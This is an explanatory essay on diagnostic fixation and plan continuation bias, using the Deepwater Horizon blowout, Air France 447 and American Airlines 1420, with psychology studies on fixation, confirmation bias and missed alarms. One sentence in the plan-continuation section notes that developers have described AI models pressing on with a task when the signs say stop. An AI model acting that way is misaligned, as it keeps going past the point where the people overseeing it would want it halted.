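No one had given the crew a written description of a successful test. BP's note to the rig that day covered the test in one sentence, and the most detailed procedure on board, from an M-I SWACO mud engineer, mainly specified how much fluid to pump. It did not cover how much should come back during a bleed, how to interpret the pressures or what to do if they looked wrong. Kaluza admitted to BP's investigators that nobody had discussed what would happen if the test failed. An early plan for leaving the well,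 which Morel circulated on April 12, had omitted the test.

BP, Transocean and the wider industry had no standard procedure for the pressure test, which the federal regulator did not yet require. Transocean expected its crews to learn the test on the job. One independent expert told the National Commission that he had to look in an academic text to find a procedure.

This helps to explain why the 15 barrels from the second bleed caused so little alarm. The volume is suspicious only to someone who expects three to five barrels, and no one had done the fairly simple calculation that gives that figure. The missing paperwork does less to explain why the men accepted 1,400 psi. At the trial, the experts agreed that people in the drilling industry readily understand the criterion, which is that a sealed well shows no pressure and no flow after bleeding. Calvin Barnhill, an expert witness for Transocean,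 said that "the tie goes to the failed test", meaning that an inconclusive result is also a failure.

### Who could have been asked

Engineers in Houston could see the rig's data on their own screens. The National Commission found no good evidence that anyone on the rig asked them about the readings before accepting the test, and neither company required them to ask. John Guide, who led BP's wells team in Houston, later said he would have expected a call. The day before, BP's men on the rig had phoned ashore about trouble circulating mud.

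The crew could have consulted senior people in person, without telephoning anyone. A party of BP and Transocean executives was touring the rig and came into the drill shack at about the time the riser was leaking. One of them, Daun Winslow of Transocean, noticed that the crew was confused about something and asked two of the rig's senior men to stay and help. With their help the crew fixed the leak, but nobody escalated the larger problem. Patrick O'Bryan, BP's vice president for drilling and completions in the Gulf of Mexico, was also on board.

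Five days after the blowout, Kaluza sent BP managers an email defending the bladder effect theory. He argued that the difference in pressure across the rubber ring would make pressure build up below it, while the ring prevented any flow. O'Bryan replied with more than 500 question marks. *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit* (2011), from the chief counsel's law firm, Bartlit Beck, argues that the blowout might never have happened if anyone had consulted O'Bryan or an engineer ashore. That seems likely, since someone who had not spent the evening in the drill shack would probably have rejected the theory.

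At 8:52 p.m., an hour after the men had accepted the test, Vidrine spoke by phone with Mark Hafle, BP's senior drilling engineer in Houston. According to BP's notes of an interview with Hafle, Vidrine mentioned the pressure on the drill pipe, and Hafle told him that a properly set up test could not show pressure on the drill pipe and none on the kill line. Hafle suggested that trapped pressure or a wrongly set valve might be the cause. Vidrine answered that he was fully satisfied because he had watched the kill line for 30 minutes without seeing a drip, and Hafle assumed there was no problem.

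The National Commission records that other interview notes suggest Vidrine may not have mentioned the drill pipe pressure, but the District Court relied on Hafle's account. BP's investigators had said they found no evidence that the crew consulted anyone outside their team about the pressure. The court rejected that statement as false because the investigators knew of the call. The call ended at 9:02 p.m., which left time to act on it before oil and gas got past the blowout preventer at about 9:38.

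### The last hour and a half

At about 8 p.m. the crew opened the rubber ring, and the weight of the fluid in the riser again held back the oil and gas. The crew then resumed pumping seawater down the drill pipe to clear the remaining mud from the riser, which steadily reduced that weight. BP's investigators calculated that the well began to flow at about 8:52 p.m., just as Vidrine and Hafle started talking.

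Between 9:01 and 9:08 p.m. the drill pipe pressure rose by 100 psi while the pumps ran at a constant rate, when it should have been falling as seawater replaced mud. The rise would have looked slight on a scrolling screen, and the District Court accepted that a competent driller might have missed it. At 9:08 p.m. the crew stopped the pumps to check that the returning spacer was free of oil before dumping it overboard. The pressure then rose by 246 psi in less than six minutes, although it should not have risen with the pumps off. Fluid also kept flowing from the well for longer than usual. BP estimated that the well had already gained about 39 barrels.

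Other work on the rig obscured some of these signs. The crew had been emptying a tank into the pipe that carried fluid back from the well, which made the flow readings harder to interpret. When they began sending the returning fluid overboard, it bypassed one of the two flow meters. The contractor's technician who monitored the well as a second check relied on that meter.

At 9:14 p.m. Vidrine ordered the pumps back on. Three minutes later the pressure spiked as one of them started, and the crew quickly shut down three pumps and sent men to investigate. They were evidently watching their instruments and willing to stop for an equipment fault. At about 9:20 p.m. Randy Ezell, the senior toolpusher, phoned Anderson to ask about the negative pressure test. Anderson said the result was good and the pumping was going fine.

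The crew noticed another odd pressure before 9:30 p.m. and had stopped all the pumps by 9:31. About 300 barrels of oil and gas had entered the well by then, according to BP's model. The drill pipe pressure rose by more than 500 psi in the next three minutes. A ship's officer saw Anderson and Revette discussing "differential pressure", apparently without much concern. The drilling experts at the trial agreed that the crew should have checked for flow and closed the well immediately. Instead, at about 9:36 p.m., the crew bled the drill pipe as they had that afternoon. The pressure dropped, but it climbed back to about 1,400 psi when they closed the valve. Oil and gas were entering the riser, above the valves that could have stopped them. Mud spilled onto the rig floor within minutes, and the gas exploded at 9:49 p.m.

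## Why did Air France 447's pilots not respond to the stall warning?

The pilots of Air France 447 had less than four and a half minutes to make sense of their readings, while the crew of the Deepwater Horizon had three hours. The pilots' most important alarm, a synthetic voice repeating the word "stall", sounded for 54 seconds without a break, and none of them mentioned it. They may have been too busy to notice it, or they may have thought it was false. They had just lost their speed readings, and several other cues suggested that the aircraft was flying too fast when it was flying too slowly. Later the alarm stopped in the deepest part of the stall and came back when the nose went down.

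Almost everything known about those minutes comes from two flight recorders, which search teams raised 23 months after the accident from a depth of 3,900 metres. The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau. The recorders captured what the aircraft did, how the pilots moved the controls and what they said, but not an image of the instrument panel or the speed on the right-hand display, which the pilot at the controls was using. Investigators had to reconstruct both, and could only infer what the pilots heard and believed.

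The captain, who had 10,988 flying hours, had left the cockpit to rest eight minutes before the trouble began. The co-pilot flying the aircraft, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 2,936 hours. The other co-pilot, in the captain's seat, was 37 and had 6,547.

### Lift, angle of attack and stall

A wing's lift depends on the density of the air, the speed and the angle at which the wing meets the air:

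lift = constant × air density × speed² × lift coefficient

The angle of attack is the angle between the aircraft's long axis and the oncoming air. The lift coefficient rises with this angle up to a maximum and then falls. Beyond the maximum, the wing is stalled, and raising the nose reduces lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, even if the aircraft is already dropping.

Angle of attack is easy to confuse with pitch, the angle of the nose above the horizon. In level flight the two are about equal. But if the nose points 15 degrees up while the aircraft descends along a path 25 degrees below the horizon, the angle of attack is 40 degrees. The pilots' displays showed pitch but not angle of attack.

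The air is thin at cruising altitude, so an airliner flies closer to a stall there than it does lower down. According to the BEA, an Airbus A330 at 80% of the speed of sound normally flies at an angle of attack about 1.5 degrees below the one that triggers the stall warning. In calm air the aircraft would have to slow by about 40 knots to trigger the warning, but turbulence or a sharp pull on the stick can trigger it immediately.

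### How ice removed the stall protection

Three forward-facing tubes, the Pitot probes, measure the pressure of the oncoming air, and the aircraft's computers use this pressure to calculate airspeed. The probes have heaters, but in some storm clouds ice crystals enter faster than the heaters can melt them. The pressure inside the probes then drops towards that of still air, and the measured speed falls sharply. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

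The computers compare the three speeds and discard one that disagrees with the other two. This guards against a fault in a single probe, but all three probes fly through the same cloud, so they can fail together. When the speeds on Air France 447 disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, the computers keep the angle of attack below the stall even if a pilot pulls the stick all the way back. Alternate law lacks this protection, so the pilots, who were now flying by hand, had to rely on the stall warning.

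The central screen listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and of the protections, but no message in the cockpit gave the cause. Air France's procedure for unreliable speed readings was mainly to switch off the automatic systems and set a known pitch and thrust. Neither co-pilot called for it, although both had noticed that the displayed speeds were wrong.

The ice did not itself make the aircraft stall. In a simulation for the BEA in which the pilot left the stick alone, the aircraft rolled slowly to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little.

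### From 35,000 feet to the sea

The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 UTC, and the aircraft rolled eight degrees to the right within two seconds. The pilot flying said he had the controls, moved the stick from side to side almost to its stops, and pulled it back. He may have pulled back to correct a descent that was not happening. The altitude calculation depends partly on measured speed, so the blocked probes made his altimeter reading drop by about 330 feet. Surprise may also explain the first pull, but the BEA found it much harder to explain why he kept pulling.

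Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees up, and the aircraft later reached a climb rate of 7,000 feet a minute. The stall warning sounded twice, each time for less than a second. The other co-pilot said they had lost the speed readings, read out some of the messages on the screen, then noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to go down. The pilot flying lowered the nose enough to slow the climb to 700 feet a minute, according to the BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011). By 2:10:49 the nose was down to about 6 degrees and the angle of attack was a little under 5 degrees. If he had kept lowering the nose, the aircraft would probably not have stalled.

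The pilot flying raised the nose again. At 2:10:51 the stall warning started and kept sounding. He pushed the engines to full thrust and continued to pull back on the sidestick. Two seconds later the aircraft began to shake, probably from buffet, the vibration that comes as air stops flowing smoothly over the wing. The aircraft rose to about 38,000 feet, losing speed as it climbed, and then began to fall.

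| Time | Altitude | Pitch | Angle of attack | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, before 2:10:05 | 35,000 ft | About 2.5° | About 2.5° | Silent |
| 2:10:51 | 37,500 ft | 7° | About 6° | Starts |
| Soon after 2:11:00 | 38,000 ft | 16° | 16° | Sounding |
| About 2:11:45 | 35,000 ft | 15° or less | Over 40° | Stops |
| 2:14:28 | Sea level | 16° | Over 35° whenever valid | On and off since 2:12 |

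By about 2:11:06 the ice had cleared and all three speed displays agreed on 185 knots, about 90 knots less than before the autopilot disconnected. For about the next half minute, the displayed speed and altitude and the stall warning were all correct. The pilot flying then said he had no control of the aircraft at all. His colleague briefly took over, but the pilot flying took control back without saying anything.

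The captain returned to the cockpit at 2:11:42, a few seconds before the warning stopped. The aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute with its engines near full power. Both co-pilots told him they had lost control, and he did not identify the stall either. At 2:13:32 the pilot flying said they were coming down to 10,000 feet. The last recorded descent rate was 10,912 feet a minute, or about 108 knots, and the ground speed was 107 knots, so the aircraft was descending at an angle of about 45 degrees. Its nose was still pointing 16 degrees above the horizontal, which, ignoring wind, makes the angle of attack about 60 degrees.

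### The 60-knot rule

The sensors that measure the angle of attack need enough airflow to give a true reading. To prevent false alarms, the computers treated the sensors' values as invalid whenever all the measured speeds were below 60 knots. The stall warning could not sound without a valid angle of attack.

The designers had not planned for a stall this deep. The forward-facing probes were by now free of ice, but air was coming steeply from below, so they measured only a fraction of the aircraft's real speed. At about 2:11:45 the measured speeds fell below 60 knots and the stall warning stopped. The BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447 on 1st June 2009* (2011) explains that speed values become invalid below 30 knots. The pilots therefore lost their speed readings again at about the same time. At 2:12:02 the pilot flying said he had no more displays.

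About 15 seconds later he pushed the nose down, which was the right thing to do. The angle of attack decreased and the measured speeds rose, so the sensor values became valid again and the stall warning came back. Raising the nose deepened the stall, but it also pushed the measured speeds back below 60 knots, which silenced the alarm. Pilots normally judge a response to a warning by whether the warning stops, so raising the nose seemed to work better than lowering it.

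The stall warning came back ten times after 2:11:45. Twice, at 2:12:52 and 2:13:52, the pilot flying pulled back while it was sounding, apparently in response, according to the BEA. The BEA may be right, but two cases in ten are weak evidence, especially because he had been pulling back for much of the time since the autopilot disconnected.

The rule cannot explain why the pilots did not respond during the first 54 seconds of the warning, when the alarm worked as intended. By the time it stopped, the angle of attack was over 40 degrees, and the BEA doubted that a crew could have recovered unless it was exceptionally determined and understood the situation. The rule probably did more to mislead the captain, who arrived just as the warning stopped and then heard it start and stop with no obvious connection to what the aircraft was doing.

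The question of how much to blame the design was sensitive in France. FlightGlobal reported that the bureau dropped a recommendation about the stall warning from its 2011 interim report as "premature". The pilots' union SNPL demanded an explanation and threatened to stop helping the investigation unless it could be sure the crew were not being made scapegoats.

### An early alarm that looked false

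The two short warnings just after the autopilot disconnected were also genuine. The pilot had pulled the aircraft past the warning threshold. The BEA calculated that the alarm should have sounded for about five seconds and then for another two, but the voice recorder picked up only 0.9 seconds and 0.4 seconds.

The stall warnings stopped before the pilots had dealt with the danger, because ice had blocked all three airspeed probes. The warning sounds when the angle of attack exceeds a threshold, which is higher at lower speeds because a wing can tolerate a larger angle when flying more slowly. The blocked probes gave the computers a speed far below the true one, which raised the threshold to about 10 degrees, well above the plane's actual angle.

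An alarm that cuts out after half a second, just as several other systems are failing, looks a lot like a fault. The other co-pilot asked "What is that?", which may be the only spoken reaction to the stall warning during the flight. The BEA took the question to mean that he thought the warning was irrelevant, though he may not have recognised such a short sound. If the pilots thought the first warning was a fault, they had a reason to distrust the same alarm when it returned 38 seconds later.

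### Cues that pointed the wrong way

The flight director is a pair of green crossbars in the middle of each pilot's main display that show how to move the nose to follow a computed path. The bars disappeared when the measured airspeeds disagreed and came back by themselves whenever two of them matched. When the bars returned at 2:10:26, they were set for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, roughly what the aircraft was already doing. From 2:10:47 to 2:11:40, nearly all of the 54 seconds that the stall warning sounded, they were set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Once the aircraft began to sink, a pilot who followed the bars would have raised the nose.

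The BEA thought the pilot flying probably followed the flight director bars. Its reconstruction shows the nose staying close to the horizontal bar, on average slightly above it, which is consistent with following the bars. But he had also been pulling back during periods when no bars were displayed. The procedure for unreliable airspeed would have had the pilots switch the flight directors off.

Other cues suggested excessive speed. A message on the central screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum. At about the moment the stall warning began, the co-pilot's probe cleared and the measured speed suddenly jumped, which probably made an arrow on the display indicate that the aircraft was accelerating. The airflow around the cockpit was also loud. The pilots had learned in training to associate the shaking, called buffet, with flying too fast as well as with stalling. On the A330 buffet occurs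 only near a stall, so it was strong evidence of one, but their training had not taught them this.

The pilots had little on the panel to confirm the stall warning. A red and black strip on the speed display normally marks the speed at which the warning sounds, but it disappeared when the computers rejected the airspeed readings. The pilots also couldn't feel the loss of speed through the stick. In many older aircraft, a pilot has to pull harder to hold the nose up as the speed falls. In alternate law, the A330 adjusted the horizontal tail automatically instead, moving it from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up over about a minute. The pilots were also flying at night in cloud, and neither could easily see how the other was moving his stick.

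### What the pilots may have heard and believed

According to AVweb's *Air France 447*, chief investigator Alain Bouillard said the pilots never mentioned the word "stall" on the voice recording. The recordings show that the alarm sounded and that the pilots did not discuss it, but any explanation of why they didn't is an inference.

The BEA could not rule out that the co-pilots never noticed the stall warning. Experiments have found that people absorbed in a demanding visual task can miss sounds. The cockpit was also already noisy, because an alarm indicating that the aircraft had left its set altitude had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning began. One co-pilot was also busy trying to get the captain back, and signalled the rest area five times between 2:11:10 and 2:11:27.

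This explanation is less convincing for the pilot flying, because he set full thrust when the alarm began, and the BEA thought he had probably perceived it. If so, he responded with only half of Air France's stall procedure, which at the time called for full thrust and a lower nose together. His training may help explain this, because both co-pilots had practised approaching a stall only at low altitude, in simulator sessions where they expected the warning. Engines have spare thrust near the ground, and the procedure for a stall warning at take-off included a nose-up pitch of 12.5 degrees. At 37,500 feet the engines had far too little thrust to hold that pitch. The pilot flying later asked whether he really had full thrust set, perhaps because it was not working.

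The pilot flying may also have taken the warning for a false alarm. Many A330 pilots believed that the aircraft could not stall, which was true in normal law but not in alternate law. His colleague had read out the change to alternate law, but there is no evidence that the pilot flying understood what it meant. Most crews who had experienced the same probe failure on earlier flights had found the stall warning surprising or irrelevant.

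The best evidence that the pilot flying feared going too fast comes from about 51 seconds after the stall warning began, when he said "I have the impression we have speed", cut the engines to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes. These actions make sense only if the aircraft is going too fast, yet less than a minute earlier he had set full thrust, which makes sense only if it is too slow. The BEA concluded that he was responding to both dangers in turn without settling on either. The Flight Safety Foundation, in its summary of the investigation, wrote that the crew either thought the warnings were spurious or mistook the buffet for a sign of overspeed. That is more definite than the evidence allows, because at least one of them may never have registered the alarm.

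The captain had less reason than the copilots to distrust the alarm, because he had not seen the speeds fail or heard the two short warnings. The BEA was certain that he heard the alarm on his way back to the cockpit and felt the shaking, although no recording could confirm either. But the alarm stopped within seconds of his arrival, and the copilots could tell him only that they had lost control and had tried everything. From then on he seems to have worked mainly from pitch and thrust. A nose 15 degrees up with the engines near full power would normally mean a climb. Only the angle of attack would have explained why the aircraft was falling, and no instrument displayed it.

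## How does a wrong first explanation survive contrary evidence?

The crews in all three accidents started from facts. The pressurizer at Three Mile Island was nearly full, fluid had leaked past the rubber ring on the Deepwater Horizon, and Air France 447's pilots had lost their speed readings. Their explanations went wrong later, when evidence arrived that did not fit. Psychologists agree that this is common but disagree about where the error begins.

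### Fixation, testing and frames

A fixation error is a failure to revise a diagnosis even though contrary evidence keeps arriving. According to *Behind Human Error*, a review of research on mistakes in operating rooms, cockpits and control rooms, the first diagnosis tends to be reasonable given what people know at the time. They then miss the contrary evidence, discount it, or persuade themselves that it doesn't contradict the diagnosis. The term applies only if the wrong diagnosis persists and people had cues available that could have made them reconsider. It doesn't cover errors made only because someone lacked the knowledge to interpret a reading.

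De Keyser and Woods, whose 1990 work the book summarises, found that fixation can take different forms. In "this and nothing else", people repeat the same action or recheck the same readings, often noticing that nothing improves. In "everything is O.K.", they explain away one sign after another and do not react. In "everything but that", they do not seem stuck because they jump between many hypotheses, but they never consider the correct one. The night crew at Three Mile Island probably came closest to the last pattern, since they attributed nearly every reading to something other than the open valve.

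Some problems, which researchers call garden-path problems, make fixation more likely. Early cues point strongly to a plausible wrong answer, and the later cues that point to the right one are usually weaker. People who fail at these problems are often using a method that works well on most others.

This failure is better known as confirmation bias, but psychologists have used that term for different things. Some mean that people discredit evidence against their beliefs, and others that people choose tests that are unlikely to prove them wrong. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that much of what looks like bias is a general habit they call positive testing. People check cases where their hypothesis predicts that something will happen, and neglect cases where it predicts that it won't.

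In an experiment published in 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three. Someone who guessed "increasing by 2" would typically try 6, 8, 10, hear that it fitted, try several more like it and become confident. But the rule was "increasing numbers", so every set that increased by 2 fitted it. To discover the mistake, they had to try a set that their guess excluded, such as 2, 4, 7, and hear that it fitted too.

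Wason had designed the task so that positive testing would mislead people. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the same guess would have been too broad instead of too narrow. Trying 1, 3, 5, which fits the guess, would then have exposed the error at once, while no set that didn't fit the guess could have exposed it. Whether positive testing misleads therefore depends on how the hypothesis is wrong, which the person testing it does not know. Klayman and Ha also describe a version of the task in which the experimenters gave the sets that broke the rule their own name. People did much better because they then had two hypotheses and ran positive tests on each.

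The Three Mile Island crew isolated the steam generator they suspected of leaking, which was a positive test of that suspicion. Closing the block valve would instead have tested a path they believed was already shut.

The data-frame account, developed by the psychologist Gary Klein and others, starts earlier, with what people notice. In *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006) propose that people approach events with at least a minimal frame already in mind, which can be a story, a map, a script or a plan. The first data suggest a frame, and the frame then "defines, connects, and filters" the data, as a later chapter by Klein and others puts it (quoted by Matuschak in *Klein et al*). On this view, what people treat as evidence depends on their frame. At Three Mile Island, the night crew saw the hot drain pipe as a familiar nuisance, while the next shift's supervisor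 saw it as the decisive fact.

These accounts predict different behavior. People who only test in the wrong places should change their minds when they get a contrary result. The Deepwater Horizon crew got one every time the pressure came back, and they reinterpreted it, so poor choice of tests cannot be the whole explanation. The data-frame account fits the crew's behavior better. Its weakness is that it fits almost anything, because after an accident one can always attribute a misreading to a wrong frame.

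### Explaining signs away one at a time

People can hold on to a wrong explanation without making a large mistake about any single sign. Suppose that the odds of a dangerous condition are 1 to 100, and that five independent signs appear in turn, each three times likelier if the danger is real than if it is not. Each sign multiplies the odds by 3:

| Signs counted together | Odds of danger | Probability of danger |
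|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| One | 3 to 100 | 3% |
| Two | 9 to 100 | 8% |
| Three | 27 to 100 | 21% |
| Four | 81 to 100 | 45% |
| Five | 243 to 100 | 71% |

Operators who start again from the base rate at each sign never put the probability of danger above 3%. Taken together, the signs make danger more likely than not, with odds of about 2.4 to 1.

Harmless explanations for individual warning signs are much less plausible when considered together. Suppose each sign appears on 20% of safe occasions and 60% of dangerous ones. One such sign is no cause for alarm, but five unrelated signs should coincide on only about 0.03% of safe occasions, compared with about 8% of dangerous ones.

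All of this assumes that the signs are independent. Even a rare common cause can make them much weaker evidence of danger. Suppose that on one safe occasion in 100, a single harmless fault produces all five signs at once, while each sign still appears on 20% of safe occasions overall. All five signs then appear together on just over 1% of safe occasions instead of 0.03%. Their combined likelihood ratio drops from 243 to about 7.6, and the probability of danger drops from 71% to about 7%.

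A single harmless explanation is therefore a serious alternative to the dangerous one if it predicts every sign, which the bladder effect theory failed to do. Needing five separate harmless explanations usually makes the alternative much weaker. Dependence between the signs can also strengthen the case for danger. If the dangerous condition tends to produce all the signs together, as the open relief valve did, seeing all of them is even stronger evidence of danger than the table suggests.

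### Diagnosing a blocked breathing tube

Accident reports cannot show how common fixation is, because investigators mostly study the cases that ended badly. Simulators allow a fairer count. Rudolph (2003), in *Into the big muddy and out again*, studied anaesthesia trainees handling a crisis in a fully staffed mock operating room with a computer-controlled mannequin. Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2008), in *The Dynamics of Diagnosing*, give the results for 39 advanced trainees from that study.

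Each trainee took over the anaesthesia of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix removed. Her blood oxygen soon began to fall because mucus had partly blocked the breathing tube. Asthma, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant could each have explained the trouble at first, but other signs contradicted each of them. Treating the wrong condition brought no lasting improvement. The scenario ran for about 25 minutes, and Rudolph tracked what the trainees said and did, then went through the video with them. She found four ways of working. The figures for diagnoses and treatment steps are averages:

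| Way of working | Trainees | Different diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite | Different treatment steps per diagnosis | Fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Vagabonding | 17 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 7 |

The fixated trainees quickly settled on a plausible diagnosis and kept returning to it, and most of them repeated the same treatment. More trainees failed by "vagabonding", moving from one diagnosis to the next without testing any of them properly, although the accident literature would lead one to expect fixation. The vagabonding trainees considered more diagnoses than anyone else, but none of these trainees fixed the problem. The adaptive trainees considered nearly as many diagnoses but worked through the standard steps for each, so they learned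 which to discard.

Rudolph derived the four groups from the same behaviour that the table measures, so the differences in diagnoses and steps partly reflect how she sorted the trainees. She also studied only trainees, in a single scenario. Still, ignorance is unlikely to explain the result, because trainees learn about blocked tubes, and Rudolph traced the failures to weaknesses in reflection and communication, not in technical knowledge.

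Morrison and colleagues then built a mathematical model of how belief affects the reading of evidence. An earlier version of their paper, *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking* (2007), sets out the equations. Belief in the leading diagnosis runs from 0 to 1, and so do the cues, where 0 is wholly against the diagnosis and 1 wholly for it:

weight given to cues = (1 − belief)^k

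what the cues seem to show = weight × what they really show + (1 − weight)

Belief then moves towards what the cues seem to show. The exponent k sets how strongly confidence reduces attention to the cues. With k = 1, a doctor who is half convinced of a diagnosis gives the cues a weight of 0.5. Cues that wholly contradict the diagnosis then seem to show 0.5, the same as the doctor's existing belief. This happens at every level of belief, so no amount of contrary evidence can lower it, and the simulated doctor fixates on the first diagnosis. With k = 0.15, the weight is about 0.9 and the same cues seem to show about 0.1, so belief falls steeply.

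Such openness can also make a doctor abandon the right diagnosis. In the simulations, the first three diagnoses were wrong and the fourth was right. At k = 0.15, the doctor dropped the fourth too, because a new alternative overtook it before the tests had produced enough support. Moderate values of k briefly protected each diagnosis from alternatives, so the doctor had time to test it. Working through the steps faster also kept some doctors from vagabonding. Because Morrison and colleagues designed the model to reproduce Rudolph's groups, it shows only that this mechanism could produce them.

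### Alarms that people do not hear

People have to notice a warning before they can explain it away. Frédéric Dehais and colleagues in Toulouse and Quebec tested whether pilots under pressure hear alarms. In a first experiment, which Labedan, Menant and colleagues describe in *Missing critical auditory alarms in aeronautics*, 14 pilots landed in a flight simulator. During one landing, a landing-gear alarm sounded while they were coping with windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Eight did not report the alarm when questioned afterwards. Seven of those eight had also continued the landing when they should have broken it off, which suggests that they had not simply heard the alarm and forgotten it.

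The larger experiment, *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, added a comparison by having 28 pilots each make two landings with the alarm, one in windshear and one without. All of them noticed it in the calm landing, so their hearing was not at fault. In windshear, 11 of them (39%) neither reported it nor reacted properly. According to Université Laval's *Des pilotes durs d'oreille* (2014), some tried to land with the wheels up. Only three of the 11 had flown the calm landing first, so recently hearing and dealing with the alarm seems to have helped considerably.

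Neither experiment could fully separate pilots who never registered the alarm from those who heard it and dismissed it. *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms* offers better evidence. Thirteen pilots in a moving simulator had to respond to particular tones while flying, and the researchers recorded their brain activity. In the difficult condition, the pilots missed 57.7% of the tones. Their brains responded more weakly to missed tones than to detected ones, both at an early stage linked to perception and at a later one linked to attention. This suggests that the pilots didn't process many of the missed sounds enough to judge them false. The best predictor of misses was how strongly a pilot's vision dominated hearing in an earlier test, while working memory did not predict them.

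Researchers are less sure what kind of demand causes the effect. *The unnoticed zoo*, a study of people who fail to notice animal sounds in music, describes an experiment in which 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone during an easy task but only seven did during a demanding one. Another team then failed to find the same effect in four experiments with sounds.

These results make it more credible, but cannot show, that a co-pilot on Air France 447 never registered the stall warning, even though it was a spoken word that sounded for 54 seconds.

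### Persistence and fixation

The strongest argument against treating all this as error is that people who stick to a working explanation are usually right. Instruments drift, alarms sound for nothing, and where danger is rare, most odd readings have an ordinary cause. *Behind Human Error* accepts that good diagnosis includes discounting false leads, and that people who respond to every change may never form a coherent picture. The 17 vagabonding trainees are evidence of this. A reader's comment on Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake* similarly cites Klein's work as showing that, in nearly all the natural settings studied, people who tried to keep an open mind did worse than the experts. But that difference may be due more to expertise than to open-mindedness.

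What people do while they remain confident distinguishes fixation from sound persistence better than confidence alone. The adaptive trainees also held diagnoses, but they kept taking new steps that could prove them wrong, while the fixated trainees mostly repeated a step that had already failed. It also matters whether people still consider a reading they have set aside when the next one arrives. On the Deepwater Horizon, Don Vidrine ordered a new test that could have shown he was wrong, but the crew then used its result to dismiss the pressure on the drill pipe.

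The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2019) advises doctors to consider a false reading last when explaining a problem. That suits an operating room, where a check is often quick and missing a real problem can kill the patient. In a plant with dozens of alarms permanently lit, operators who followed this advice for every odd reading would have little time for anything else.

*Behind Human Error* reports that it usually takes someone with a fresh view to break a fixation, as the incoming supervisor did at Three Mile Island. A newcomer's success is good evidence that the available readings could support the right answer, but weaker evidence that the first team reasoned badly, because the newcomer arrives after more signs have appeared and sees them all at once.

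## Why do crews continue with a plan when the signs say stop?

Plan continuation bias is the tendency to stick with a plan after conditions call for abandoning it. Pilots call it "press-on-itis", and developers have described AI models that persist with a task in a similar way. A crew can show this bias even when it sees the danger fairly well, whereas a fixation error concerns what people believe is happening. The two often occur together, because a crew that misjudges the danger has less reason to change its plan.

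The concept comes largely from NASA's Ames Research Center. *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (Orasanu and Martin, 1998) examined 37 accidents that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had attributed at least partly to the crew. The NTSB had found tactical decision errors in 25 of them. Often, the crew had kept to its original plan while conditions were ambiguous or changing. According to *Continuation Bias*, a reference article on aviation safety, almost 75% of the tactical decision errors followed this pattern.

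In *The Limits of Expertise*, Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos (2007) analysed the 19 major American airline accidents from 1991 to 2000 in which the NTSB found crew error to be a cause. For each accident, they asked why any crew with the same information might have been vulnerable to the same errors. In *Pressing the Approach*, a 2006 article for the Flight Safety Foundation, Berman and Dismukes report that plan continuation bias was apparent in at least nine of the 19. They also cite a task force that found press-on-itis in 42% of the accidents and incidents it reviewed.

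Like the accident reports on fixation, these counts mostly leave out the cases that ended well. Orasanu and Martin acknowledged in a note that nobody knew how often pilots had continued in very similar conditions without harm.

### American Airlines flight 1420

One of the 19 accidents was that of American Airlines flight 1420 at Little Rock, Arkansas, on June 1, 1999. The flight was due to leave Dallas/Fort Worth at about 8:28 p.m., according to Code7700's *Case Study American Airlines 1420*, but it left more than two hours late. *Human Error or System Error* (Dismukes, 2009) gives a timeline of what followed.

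At 10:54 p.m. the airline's dispatcher told the pilots there were thunderstorms on both sides but Little Rock was clear, and suggested they hurry. The pilots judged from their radar that the storms were about 15 miles from the airport and that they had time to land. Airline crews often fly between storm cells and usually land, so this was a normal plan.

As the pilots approached, controllers gave them a series of reports that the wind was getting worse. The pilots discussed whether the wind still allowed a legal landing, but never discussed abandoning the approach. At 11:39 p.m. they received a wind-shear alert with nine pieces of information, more than most people can hold in mind at once. The pilots asked for a runway that lined up better with the wind, but the route to it pointed their radar away from the airport for seven minutes.

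The crew tried to land ahead of the storm with a quick visual approach. They lost sight of the airport at 11:44 p.m. and asked for directions to an instrument approach, which took them deeper into the storm. They also asked for a tight approach, which left them less time. On one of the last turns before the runway, the captain said "Aw, we're going right into this", according to AIN's *Stormy night approach into LIT was 'a can of worms'* (2008).

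At 11:47 p.m. a controller reported wind from 350 degrees at 30 knots, gusting to 45. The first officer read it back as 030 degrees at 45 knots, and the controller did not catch the mistake. The runway pointed to roughly 40 degrees, so a 45-knot gust from 350 degrees would blow across it at about 34 knots, which exceeded the airline's crosswind limit. The same gust from 030 degrees would blow across it at only about 8 knots, within the limit.

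The pilots had been awake for at least 16 hours. In the rush they forgot to arm the spoilers, panels that rise from the wings at touchdown to cut lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels so the brakes can grip. The captain lost sight of the runway in heavy rain, found it again and touched down at 11:50 p.m. The spoilers stayed down, and 24 seconds later the aircraft crashed beyond the end of the runway, killing the captain and ten other people.

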